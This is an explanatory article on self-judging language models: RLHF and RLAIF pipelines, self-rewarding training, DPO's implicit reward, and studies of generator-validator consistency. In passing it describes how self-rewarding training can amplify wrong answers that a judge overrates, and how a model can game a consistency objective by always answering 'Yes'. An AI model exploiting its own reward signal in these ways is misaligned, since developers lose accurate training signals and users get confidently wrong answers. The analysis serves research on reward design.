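# Can a language model serve as its own reward model or classifier when its answers and its judgments disagree?

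## How a language model comes to judge its own answers

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. People use such models to answer questions and, increasingly, to judge answers, including answers the same model has just written. A model's judgments sometimes contradict its answers. In September 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT replied "15" to "what is 7+8" and "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported this case in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They use the term *generator query* for a prompt that asks for an answer in free text. A *validator query* shows the model an answer and asks whether it is correct. "Generator" and "validator" are two roles of one model. Nearly any task can be put in both forms. For example, after asking a model for a more humorous version of a sentence, one can ask it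 which of the two sentences is funnier.

GPT-4, a leading model at the time, contradicted itself in about a quarter of the tests Li and colleagues ran. This is a nuisance for someone chatting with a model, but it is more serious if developers train the model on its own verdicts. Li and colleagues made that connection in passing when they wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback and classification tasks use validator queries "as reward models and classifiers". Whether they are right about reinforcement learning depends on what the reward model is.

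### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned text predictors into usable assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to sample requests, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those replies.

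Next came the comparisons. For each prompt the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs, and every ranking breaks up into pairs (nine outputs give 36). On these pairs the researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to human choices:

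P(people prefer a to b, given x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that people pick answer a is 50%, and if a's reward is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt matter, so adding a constant to all of those rewards doesn't change the predictions. The human choices are an imperfect standard, since the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

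In the last step the fine-tuned model becomes the *policy*, the model in training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving aside an optional extra term that preserves general language ability, the objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

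The first term is the average reward over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, also called the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the policy toward odd texts that the reward model overrates, since the reward model was trained only on answers from earlier models.

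The policy never judges itself in this pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a fine-tuned language model, but they removed its output layer and had it return a number instead of words, so it cannot answer a "True or False" question. They used only reward models of 6 billion parameters, because training one of 175 billion could be unstable. The remark about validator queries therefore holds strictly only where a prompted language model supplies the reward. For ordinary RLHF it is an analogy, based on the fact that a reward model and a prompted validator both take a question with an answer and return an assessment. ChatGPT's "False" about 7+8 is thus no evidence that the reward model used to train it would have scored "15" badly. In the conference version of the paper, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) changed "classification tasks" in the remark to evaluation by language-model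 judges and "classifiers" to "critique models", but they kept the mention of RLHF.

### How the judge moved inside the model

Researchers put the analogy into practice in stages. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies to harmful requests using a short list of written principles (the "constitution"), then fine-tuned it on the rewritten replies. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of replies. For each pair, the researchers gave a *feedback model* a validator query in comparative form, which presented the replies as options A and B with one of 16 principles for choosing between them. They then read off the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B".

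Still, the feedback model's judgments shaped the policy only indirectly. The feedback model was typically a plain pretrained model, not the policy itself. Its 182,831 comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, were used to train a separate preference model (another name for a reward model), which then gave the reward. Probabilities worked much better as labels than yes-or-no answers. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly 0 or 100%, and limiting them to between 40 and 60% gave better results. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained on human labels for harm, though with too much training it could fall into stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

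This family of methods is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it statistically as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with an AI's estimate of that probability, so the results depend on how close the estimate is and how its bias affects training.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the size gap between judge and policy. The researchers first used a large Google model to judge a much smaller policy. Human raters preferred the trained policy's summaries 71% of the time to those of its starting point, a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts and their summaries. Training on human feedback scored 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the judge was the same size as the policy, raters still preferred the trained policy's summaries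 68% of the time. The judges, especially the small ones, tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

They then dropped the separate reward model. In *direct RLAIF* the judge reads a prompt and an answer and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Rather than take the single most likely rating, the method takes the average weighted by the judge's probabilities,

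s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10,

and rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. For helpful dialogue the judge and the initial policy were the very same model, and raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time. A model's verdicts can thus hold information that its answers do not yet reflect. But the raters were judging how helpful a reply was, where a mistaken fact may pass unnoticed, and the judge stayed frozen while the policy moved on.

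Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change during training. Their model, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, writes four answers to a prompt and scores each out of five against a written list of criteria. It scores each answer three times, and the scores are averaged to reduce noise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, which is discarded if their scores tie. The pairs train the next version of the model, which both writes and scores the answers used to train the version after that. The first version learned from 3,200 human-written examples and from 1,630 examples of scoring, selected for agreement with human rankings. After that, any mistakes a version makes in scoring affect the training of the next version, which then becomes the judge. Yuan and colleagues reported that the model improved at both answering and judging over their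 iterations.

Developers of large commercial models have since adopted loops of this kind, mostly for tasks that no program can check. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that ranks its own outputs in pairs for tasks such as creative writing. Its developers keep training the model's judging on problems with checkable answers, hoping that this also improves its judgments on other tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the policy itself for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy judges answers using written scoring guides, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its answering. When Anthropic presented a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude produces rankings of possible responses, which can then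 help train later versions. None of these is a pure closed loop, because each uses human-written guides, human preference data or checkable problems at some point. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, uses a stricter definition, reserving "self-reward" for a policy that improves on its own feedback without additional rules or external models.

### The reward implicit in a policy

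Yuan and colleagues trained on their pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no reward model at all. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave their paper the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and the claim is a mathematical one. The RLHF objective above has an exact solution. For a given reward r, the best policy is

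π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy takes the reference model and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, it cancels. One can therefore put the log-ratios in place of the rewards and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, by minimising the average over pairs of

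− log σ( β · log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − β · log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) )

with a the preferred answer and b the rejected one. The quantity β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) is the policy's *implicit reward*. Some later methods read it off a trained model and use it to score new answers, in place of a separate reward model.

The implicit reward measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, rather than the model's judgment of the answer. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises one answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers another's from 0.60 to 0.54. The implicit rewards are about +0.07 and −0.01, so the first answer has the higher reward even though the model is still more than thirteen times as likely to write the second. Before any preference training, the policy is identical to the reference, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero. Neither the training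 nor the reward calculation uses a validator query, so the model's reply to one may differ from both the implicit reward and the answer it would most likely write.

### Three uses of a self-judgment, and when each is sound

A written verdict also usually has to be converted to a number before an algorithm can use it. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that the model replies "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Such a score can be used to reward a model in training, choose among several answers, or classify one output as acceptable or not. The score is *sound* for a given purpose if acting on it moves outputs toward what is correct or, where there is no correct answer, toward what people want. Agreement with another judge is not enough to make a score sound. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) presents a method that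 trains a model to predict the score a judge will give its output, but a model that predicted those scores perfectly would reproduce the judge's mistakes.

Choosing among answers is the least demanding use of a judge. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes N answers and a judge picks one. The judgment is sound if the pick is correct more often than an answer drawn at random, so only the order of the scores within each question matters. Zhang and colleagues used this method to raise the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. However, their judge was a specially trained model that scored a different model's answers, and models that they only prompted to judge did worse.

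A classifier must accept or reject each output on its own, so the level of the score matters as well as the order. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4 for 7+8=15 and 0.1 for 7+8=14. Best-of-N picks 15, but a classifier with a threshold of one half rejects it. The judge ranks these answers correctly but can't classify them correctly unless someone lowers the threshold, and no single threshold will work if scores run high on some questions and low on others. The implicit reward inherently has this problem, because the term that cancels between answers to the same prompt differs from one prompt to the next. Whether a judge is sound for classifying also depends on which errors the user can tolerate. The tolerable share of wrongly accepted outputs may be very different for a filter for dangerous instructions and one for spelling mistakes.

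As a reward, the score has to put correct answers above wrong ones on average, among the answers that the policy writes. Many algorithms, including the one in *Kimi K2*, subtract the mean reward for each prompt, so with the numbers above, the answer 15 would still become more likely relative to 14. If the developers recorded only the verdicts, both answers would count as "No" and the model would learn nothing from the pair. Unlike the other two uses, a reward also changes the answers that the judge will see next. A judge might be right about nearly everything the policy writes today but give top marks to one rare kind of wrong answer. Such a judge does little harm as a filter, but as a reward it makes that kind of answer more common with every update. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) identifies the assumption behind self-rewarding training that a model's verdict on an answer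 it is shown can stand in for correctness. For a reward, that assumption has to remain true of the answers that training brings about.

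## What counts as a model disagreeing with itself

Whether a model's verdicts can stand in for correctness depends partly on how often they match its answers. In its simplest form, generator-validator consistency is the share of a model's answers that its validator accepts in a fresh prompt. An answer and its verdict are consistent if the verdict is "Yes".

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as a score φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) for two prompts and their replies, which is 0 if the replies are compatible and −1 if they are not. Comparing a generator with a validator is a special case in which the second prompt asks about the first reply. The definition also covers a model that changes its answer when the user voices an opinion.

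Li and colleagues saw that under the simple definition, a model that answers "Yes" to every validator query is perfectly consistent. It would accept its own answer to 7+8 whether it had written 15 or 14. This flaw also matters for training, because a model can learn to answer "Yes" more easily than it can learn to be right. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining any consistency objective with one tied to ground truth.

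### Tests that a model cannot pass by always answering "Yes"

Li and colleagues repaired the definition in two ways. For some tasks they ask the generator at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer. Asked about 89541 − 9374, for example, a model offered 80167 as its correct answer and 98815 as its incorrect one. The validator then sees one of these and must reply "True" or "False". The pair is consistent if the verdict matches the request. Suppose the validator replies "True" to a share A of the answers written as correct and to a share B of those written as incorrect. With both requests equally common,

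consistency = ½ · (A + 1 − B)

A model that always answers "True" has A = B = 1 and scores 50%, the same as a model that flips a coin.

For other tasks, the validator chooses between two options, A and B, in shuffled order. When the task is to make a sentence funnier, the options are the original and the rewrite, and the model's answer and judgment are consistent if the validator picks the rewrite. Here too, a model that always picks A scores 50%.

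The six tasks covered a range of skills:

- *Arithmetic*: addition and subtraction with numbers of up to five digits.
- *Plan arithmetic*: changing one number in an equation such as 4·19 + 3·11 = 109 so that the result is a given target, such as 52.
- *Prompt prioritisation*: keeping to an assigned persona when the task conflicts with it, such as an advocate of gun control who has to write about the benefits of the right to bear arms.
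- *Question answering*: trivia questions, for which the model writes one correct and one misleading answer and later has to pick out the correct one.
- *Style transfer*: rewriting a sentence in a given style.
- *Harmful questions*: giving a harmless reply to a harmful question.

The first two tasks and the last used random requests, and the other three used shuffled options. The results, in per cent, date from June 2023:

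| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Question answering | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

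The first three models came from OpenAI, and Alpaca-30B was an open model. All four are several generations old, so the numbers are of historical interest. Consistency varied more between tasks than between the OpenAI models. GPT-4 was nearly always consistent on trivia but close to chance on prompt prioritisation, and which model was most consistent depended on the task. Alpaca's average includes a task that the others lack; without it, Alpaca would score 61.5%.

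A low consistency score does not show whether the generator or the validator failed. Suppose a model is very bad at plan arithmetic but good at checking it. When asked for a correct way to reach 52, it proposes 4·7 + 3·11, which is 61, and the validator correctly replies "False". If this happens every time, and the validator also rejects every answer that was meant to be incorrect, then A = B = 0 and consistency is 50%. Alpaca's scores near 50% could come from a validator that guesses, or from a generator that rarely gets the sums right and a validator that correctly rejects the wrong ones.

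### Measurements on newer models

No one has rerun the 2023 test on each new generation of models, so there are no directly comparable results to show a trend. More recent studies use similar designs but different material.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme), and then asked them in a separate query whether the text was an example. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology. The paper reports an "incoherence" score on which 1 means chance, so half the score is the share of cases in which a model's judgment contradicted what it wrote. That share was 32% for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem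 in writing before they answer. That may have helped, although the reasoning model o1-mini had a rate of 8%, higher than the 4.5% of Gemini 2.0, which is not a reasoning model.

The best models are close to perfect at judging easy statements. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), models judged truths and lies they had generated themselves, and Claude 4 Opus correctly judged 99.7% of its own. It also scored between 99.4% and 99.8% on statements by four other models, so its score on its own statements probably reflects how easy they were to judge more than any special agreement between a model and itself.

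*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, with twelve kinds of check on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one check, the model names an example of a concept and lists attributes that the example has, then judges whether it has them all. In another, the list must include at least one false attribute. GPT-5.1 confirmed 98% of its true lists and recognised 96% of its false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all of its false lists but confirmed only 39% of its true ones. Sonnet would therefore seem worse than chance on the first check alone and perfectly consistent on the second. Averaging the two, as in the formula above, gives about 70%.

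This test has the earlier flaw too. Ten of the twelve checks end in a yes-or-no question to which the consistent reply is always "yes". Even for false lists, the model has to confirm that the example does *not* have all the attributes. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for chance by rescaling the scores so that a coin flip gets 0, but a model that always answers "yes" still gets 1. They acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to answer "yes". The models clearly did not answer "yes" to everything, but some of the differences between them may come from this tendency.

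The check with the lowest agreement can also record an inconsistency when the model's judgment is correct. The model must give a correct answer with an explanation that lacks a key step, then confirm that the explanation is incomplete, which the ten models did only 46% of the time. In the prompt's sample answer, 11 is the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it "isn't divisible by 2 or 3". This explanation is sufficient, since any composite number up to 12 is divisible by 2 or 3, but Mancoridis and Hitzig consider it incomplete because it doesn't rule out divisibility by 5. A validator that correctly declined to call it incomplete would therefore be recorded as inconsistent.

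The study's main finding is that more consistent models repeated more of the clinical mistakes in a set that doctors had verified, but this association weakened substantially without that same check on incomplete explanations. The association held between models (p = 0.036) and disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within one model (p = 0.66). This is too little evidence to show that consistency makes models less reliable, but it gives no reason to treat a consistent model as an accurate one.

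A model can also agree with itself because it makes the same mistake when answering and when judging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct answers but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It was also less likely to reject its own wrong answers than those of any other model it checked. Both tendencies raise its consistency, but the second does so because the model misses its own errors.

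### Agreement over all candidate answers

The tests so far look only at answers that the model wrote. A judge may have to score answers that the model would hardly ever write, including those of other models. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore ask for more. For a set of candidate answers, right and wrong, they compute two numbers and require them to rise and fall together. The generator's number is the log-odds of the answer,

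l_G = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that the model begins its reply with the first token (word or word fragment) of that answer. The validator's number is

l_V = log( P("Yes") / P("No") )

for the question whether the answer is correct. The measure of consistency is the Pearson correlation between the two over all questions and candidates. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

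Rodriguez and colleagues give two examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but is unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. A test that only asks the model to judge its own answers could find the disagreement about olives but would miss the one about poodles, because the model is unlikely to produce "mammal" as an answer.

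The model's correlation was 0.76 for naming the category of a thing, but much of this arises because both of the numbers being correlated tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The correlation was 0.55 among right answers alone and 0.45 among wrong ones. For trivia, where the data contained only right answers, it was 0.19. The correlation also depended on the wording of the prompts. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 with three other pairs of prompts for the category task, so a single figure describes a model together with a particular pair of prompts.

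Correlation is also unaffected by the overall level of the scores. A validator with negative log-odds for every candidate answers "No" to all of them, but its scores may still correlate perfectly with the generator's. The graded measure and the yes-or-no measure can therefore give opposite results for the same model.

Rodriguez and colleagues call a lack of correlation the "generator-validator gap", but other papers use "gap" for a difference in skill. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, uses the same phrase to mean that models' ability to validate answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them. Each model there validated answers from a different model, so no model was contradicting itself. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call the difference in skill the "generation-verification gap". They complain that researchers use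 this term, too, for several distinct things, such as recognising a fact more easily than recalling it, checking a solution more easily than finding it, and appreciating good prose without being able to write it.

How often a model disagrees with itself is different from how much its answers improve when it verifies them. A model that is wrong half the time and approves everything it writes never disagrees with itself, but filtering its answers by its own verdicts doesn't improve them, because a judge can improve a set of answers only if it rates some higher than others.

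### Why a correct answer can be improbable

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of *RankAlign*'s four authors, identifies a problem with asking for a plain correlation. Its example is a request to name a noble gas. There are seven, including helium and oganesson, an artificial element that few texts mention. A good validator accepts both, but a good generator can say "helium" far more often without being inconsistent. The same happens when one right answer has two names. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but the first is more common. The generator's probability therefore depends on both how likely an answer is to be right and how often people say it, and right answers have to share the available probability.

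To separate these, Rodriguez and colleagues work out how a generator and a validator would be related in a rational agent. The agent is unsure which answers to a question are right. Think of an answer key that marks every possible answer as right or wrong. The agent does not know the true key, but it assigns a probability P(v) to each possible key v. Its validator gives an answer y the total probability of the keys that mark y as right:

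V(y) = sum of P(v) over all keys v that mark y as right

When someone asks the agent for a right answer, it picks a key according to these probabilities and then names one of the answers that the key marks as right. Let π(y | v) be the probability of naming y given the key v. It reflects habits of speech, such as a preference for helium over oganesson, and it is zero whenever v marks y as wrong, since the agent never offers an answer it believes to be wrong. The probability of hearing y is therefore

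G(y) = sum of P(v) · π(y | v) over all keys v that mark y as right

The average of π(y | v) over those keys, weighted by their probabilities, is this sum divided by V(y). Writing a(y) for that average,

G(y) = V(y) · a(y)

The chance that the agent names y equals the chance that it believes y is right, times the chance that it would mention y if it believed that.

Now someone asks the agent for a *wrong* answer. It picks a key in the same way and names something that the key marks as wrong. With b(y) as the average chance of naming y over the keys that mark it as wrong, the same reasoning gives

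G′(y) = (1 − V(y)) · b(y)

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging produces their Theorem 1:

V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = ( G(y) / G′(y) ) · r(y), where r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

The theorem requires V(y) to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that neither side involves dividing by zero. Taking logarithms,

log-odds of the validator = log G(y) − log G′(y) + log r(y)

If an answer's popularity has the same effect whether the agent's goal is to be right or wrong, then a(y) = b(y), r(y) = 1, and the last term disappears. This leaves the *frequency-corrected score*, which is the log-probability of y when the model is asked for a right answer minus its log-probability when the model is asked for a wrong one.

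Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 99% sure helium is a noble gas, 99% sure oganesson is one, and gives nitrogen, which is not a noble gas, a 2% chance of being one. Suppose also that the chance it mentions a gas that fits the request is 40% for helium, 10% for nitrogen and 0.1% for oganesson.

| Answer | V: believed right | G: named as a right answer | G′: named as a wrong answer | log G − log G′ |
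|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.004 | 4.6 |
| Oganesson | 0.99 | 0.00099 | 0.00001 | 4.6 |
| Nitrogen | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.098 | −3.9 |

Helium's raw generator probability is 400 times oganesson's, and nitrogen's is twice oganesson's. The corrected score is the same for the two noble gases, helium and oganesson, and far lower for nitrogen.

### How well the correction works

Rodriguez and colleagues stress that a language model, unlike such an agent, has no stored probability for each answer key. They estimate V from the probability of "Yes" in reply to a validator query, G from the ordinary question, and G′ from a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer. The estimate of G′ is probably the weakest, because developers seldom train models to give wrong answers on request. It is also crucial when the model is confident. If V(y) is 0.99, G′(y) should be tiny, and the corrected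 score depends on its exact value.

The neglected term log r(y) is another source of error when it varies between answers to the same question. If it is constant, it shifts all the scores equally and leaves their order and correlation unchanged. But someone who wants a wrong answer to the noble gas question might well choose a near miss. If the agent named nitrogen 40% of the time rather than 10% when it wanted to be wrong, nitrogen's corrected score would fall from −3.9 to −5.3 with no change in belief. The order of the scores stays the same in this example, but it might change for two answers whose chances of being right are closer together. Rodriguez and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat r as 1 but concede that they cannot estimate it even in simple cases.

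They also try a correction that needs less compute, which subtracts the log-probability of the text with no question before it. This penalises phrases that are common in general. They tested both corrections on models before any training for consistency. For tasks with precise formatting instructions, the correlation between generator and validator scores rose from 0.16 to 0.25 with the wrong-answer correction and to 0.44 with the no-question correction. For naming members of a category, it rose from 0.32 to 0.48 and 0.50, respectively. One prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, and short, generic emails with too few placeholders had high generator scores. For that prompt, the no-question correction raised the correlation from −0.24 to 0.64.

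Rodriguez and colleagues' results include an exception to their claim that both corrections improve the correlation on all tasks. For Python programs, the correction that needs less compute lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while the wrong-answer correction raised it to 0.39. Both corrections made the generator's score better at separating right programs from wrong ones, so with the first correction the score became more accurate but agreed less with the validator.

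Some of what *RankAlign* counted as inconsistency is therefore an effect of word frequency. It is unclear how much of the rest is real inconsistency, because a correlation below 1 may result from conflicting judgments, a varying r or poor estimates of the three probabilities.

### Telling a real contradiction from an apparent one

The agent model also offers a test for single answers that does not involve r. The averages a(y) and b(y) are themselves probabilities and cannot exceed 1. From G(y) = V(y) · a(y) it follows that G(y) can't be larger than V(y), and from the equation for G′ that G′(y) can't be larger than 1 − V(y). Together,

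G(y) ≤ V(y) ≤ 1 − G′(y)

Some set of beliefs and habits of speech could account for how a model treats that answer if and only if the model's probabilities satisfy this condition. When they do, the disagreement may be only apparent.

A low G with a high V is always permissible, so the poodle example is not a contradiction. The model judges "mammal" to be correct but is more likely to continue the sentence with something else, perhaps "dog". If ChatGPT answers 7+8 with "15" almost every time but gives "True" a probability below one half when judging that answer, then G is greater than V and the model contradicts itself. When a question has only one right answer and one usual way of writing it, as this one does, a(y) is close to 1 and the two probabilities should nearly match.

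The olives example is harder to judge. "Fruit" was the most likely continuation, but when there are many possible continuations, even the most likely may have a probability of only 0.3. If the validator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.35, it will answer "No" and still satisfy the inequality. Similarly, a sensible forecaster can name the most likely winner of a race between ten well-matched runners, then answer "probably not" when asked whether that runner will win. A yes-or-no consistency test counts such a pair of answers as a contradiction, although we should expect it from an uncertain model. Li and colleagues avoid this by having the validator choose between two options, since the best guess should still beat the alternative.

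Applying the test takes some care with the estimates:

- *The generator's probability* should include every wording of the same answer, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count together.
- *The validator's probability* should be an average over several phrasings of the question. One validator prompt that Rodriguez and colleagues use tells the model to answer "NO" if it is uncertain. A low probability of "Yes" may then show only that the model followed this instruction.
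- *Repetition* matters because replies vary. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of their checks five times each, an average of 92% of the runs agreed with the most common outcome. Disagreements were somewhat less stable than agreements, so a single mismatch is weak evidence.

The left half of the inequality alone would have the same flaw as before, because a validator that accepts everything has V = 1, which is never below G. The right half excludes such a validator by limiting V. If a model asked for a wrong answer to 7+8 writes "14" with a probability of 0.3, its validator may give "14" at most 0.7.

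Asking for a complete list of right answers also helps, because the generator no longer has to choose between them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging whether answers were acceptable in the simplest type of task. At listing the acceptable answers, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower, with written reasoning switched off. Rarity is not a good reason to leave an answer off a complete list, but a model might still fail to recall an answer that it would recognise.

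When only one answer can be right, a tester can also show the validator several rival answers, and the probabilities of "Yes" should add up to no more than 1. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts and later on changed versions of them. When asked a question, the models gave the new answer, but their validators accepted both the old and the new. If a tester had shown the validator only the model's current answer, the two would have agreed perfectly. Accepting both answers would be a contradiction if the fact were a country's capital, but one of the invented facts was a cure for a disease, and a disease can have two cures.

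Davidson and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 show the opposite case. On the scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model accepted the right score 80% of the time and a wrong one 12% of the time. They calculate that it would accept both of two conflicting scores in about 10% of disputes. But the two acceptance rates add up to less than 100%, so a model that was merely unsure of the score, and gave each verdict separately, could produce the same result without holding contradictory beliefs.

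## Which judgment is right when the two differ

When a validator rejects the generator's answer, either one may be wrong. The validator was wrong to reject the claim that olives are fruit, but it would be right to reject 4·7 + 3·11 as a way to reach 52.

How often a rejection is right depends on three numbers. Let g be the share of the generator's answers that are right, t the validator's true-positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and f its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). Then

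share of rejections that are right = (1 − g)(1 − f) / [ (1 − g)(1 − f) + g(1 − t) ]

On old basketball scores, GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of right answers (t = 0.80) and 12% of wrong ones (f = 0.12). When Davidson and colleagues asked it for the scores directly, it was right half the time. If the same rates held for its own answers, then out of 100 answers it would reject 44 of the 50 wrong ones and 10 of the 50 right ones, so 81% of its rejections would be correct. With a generator that was right 90% of the time, the same validator would reject about 9 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so only 33% of its rejections would be correct. That is still better than the 10% expected from rejecting answers at random, but a rejected answer would more likely be right than wrong.

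The rates may well not hold for the model's own answers, though. Davidson and colleagues made the wrong scores by altering real ones, whereas a model already gives a high probability to its own wrong answers.

### Why checking may be easier than answering

Each of the three kinds of gap that Davidson and colleagues distinguish comes with its own reason to expect a better validator.

When a language model's answer and judgment differ on a fact, the model has fewer replies to choose from when judging than when answering. To name the capital of France, it has to produce "Paris" out of its whole vocabulary, but to confirm that answer, it only has to choose between two replies, such as "yes" and "no".

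Factoring is an example of a *computational* gap between finding an answer and checking it. It takes some searching to find two factors of 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is correct. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to logical deduction, where a solver has to find a chain of steps from the premises to the conclusion and a checker only has to test each step. Davidson and colleagues write that finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, but for the problems behind the P versus NP question this is still a conjecture. The judge's advantage also depends on what it sees. For example, a judge that sees only the answer "1,229" to the question of how many primes are below 10,000 has to count them again.

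When the gap between a model's answers and its judgments is aesthetic, as when it can appreciate prose it couldn't write, there is no ground truth. A judgment can then be right only in the sense that people would agree with it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument: producing a valid answer implicitly requires judging, for each possible answer, whether it is valid. They prove a version of this for a classifier built from the model's own probabilities. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half the texts in the test are valid, and half are errors drawn at random from E, each with the same chance. Then

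generative error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the accepted texts as a group and their true probability. It tends to be small after pretraining. If errors also far outnumber valid texts, a model that classifies badly must make errors about twice as often when it writes.

This theorem gives little support to self-judging, because the wrong answers in the test are chosen at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns 90% probability to one wrong date for someone's birthday, 5% to the right date, and the rest evenly to the other 363 dates. The classifier accepts both the right date and the most probable wrong one. It gets 99.9% of the test right, since a randomly chosen wrong date is almost never the one it accepts. Yet it accepts the wrong date that the model gives nine times out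 of ten. Kalai and colleagues' classifier is also not a prompted validator, and the two may disagree.

### How models learn, forget and update facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts so that they would know exactly what a model had been trained on and could see when a factual gap appears. The facts covered six areas, such as medicine and politics, with 25 in each. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences for each fact and fine-tuned eight open models on them. The models were Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, each in a small version of 3 to 4 billion parameters and a larger one of 11 to 14 billion.

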